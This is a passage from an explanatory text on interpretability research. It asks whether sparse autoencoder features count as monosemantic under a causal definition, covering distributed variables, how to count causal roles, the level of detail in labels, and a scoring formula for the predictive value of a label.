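The causal definition also assumes that a model computes with variables that each have one meaning. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions this assumption, which it says underlies much work on SAEs. There is some evidence that single features are often the wrong unit. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* found that, in three models, combinations of features matched human concepts consistently better than the best single feature did. If a model spreads one variable over several features, none of them meets the causal condition, however well each matches a narrower proxy.

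Counting causal roles also takes judgement. The Arabic feature makes Arabic letters more likely and some punctuation less likely, and Noël found that a feature's effect can vary greatly from token to token. Researchers might disagree about whether this is one role whose effects depend on context or several roles.

Whether a feature meets the condition about splitting depends on the level of detail. Splitting a single base64 feature into separate features for letters and digits doesn't help identify which texts contain base64, but it does help predict the next token. The single feature is therefore monosemantic for the first purpose but not the second. This is reasonable, but a researcher who chooses the level of detail after seeing the results could make almost any feature pass.

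One safeguard is to measure how much a finer label improves predictions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines the value of a label $e$ for a feature as

$$P(e) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_e(z), y(z))\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[s(p_0(z), y(z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a new text, $y(z)$ is the feature's activation on it, $p_e(z)$ is a judge's prediction from the label, and $p_0(z)$ is a prediction made without any information. The function $s$ scores each prediction, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over the new texts. If "base64" scores 0.30 for a feature and "base64 digits" scores 0.45, the finer label describes that feature better. The paper treats such a score as evidence of monosemanticity, not proof. The score measures only how well a label predicts activations, so a researcher would still need ablations to learn whether the model treats digits and letters differently.
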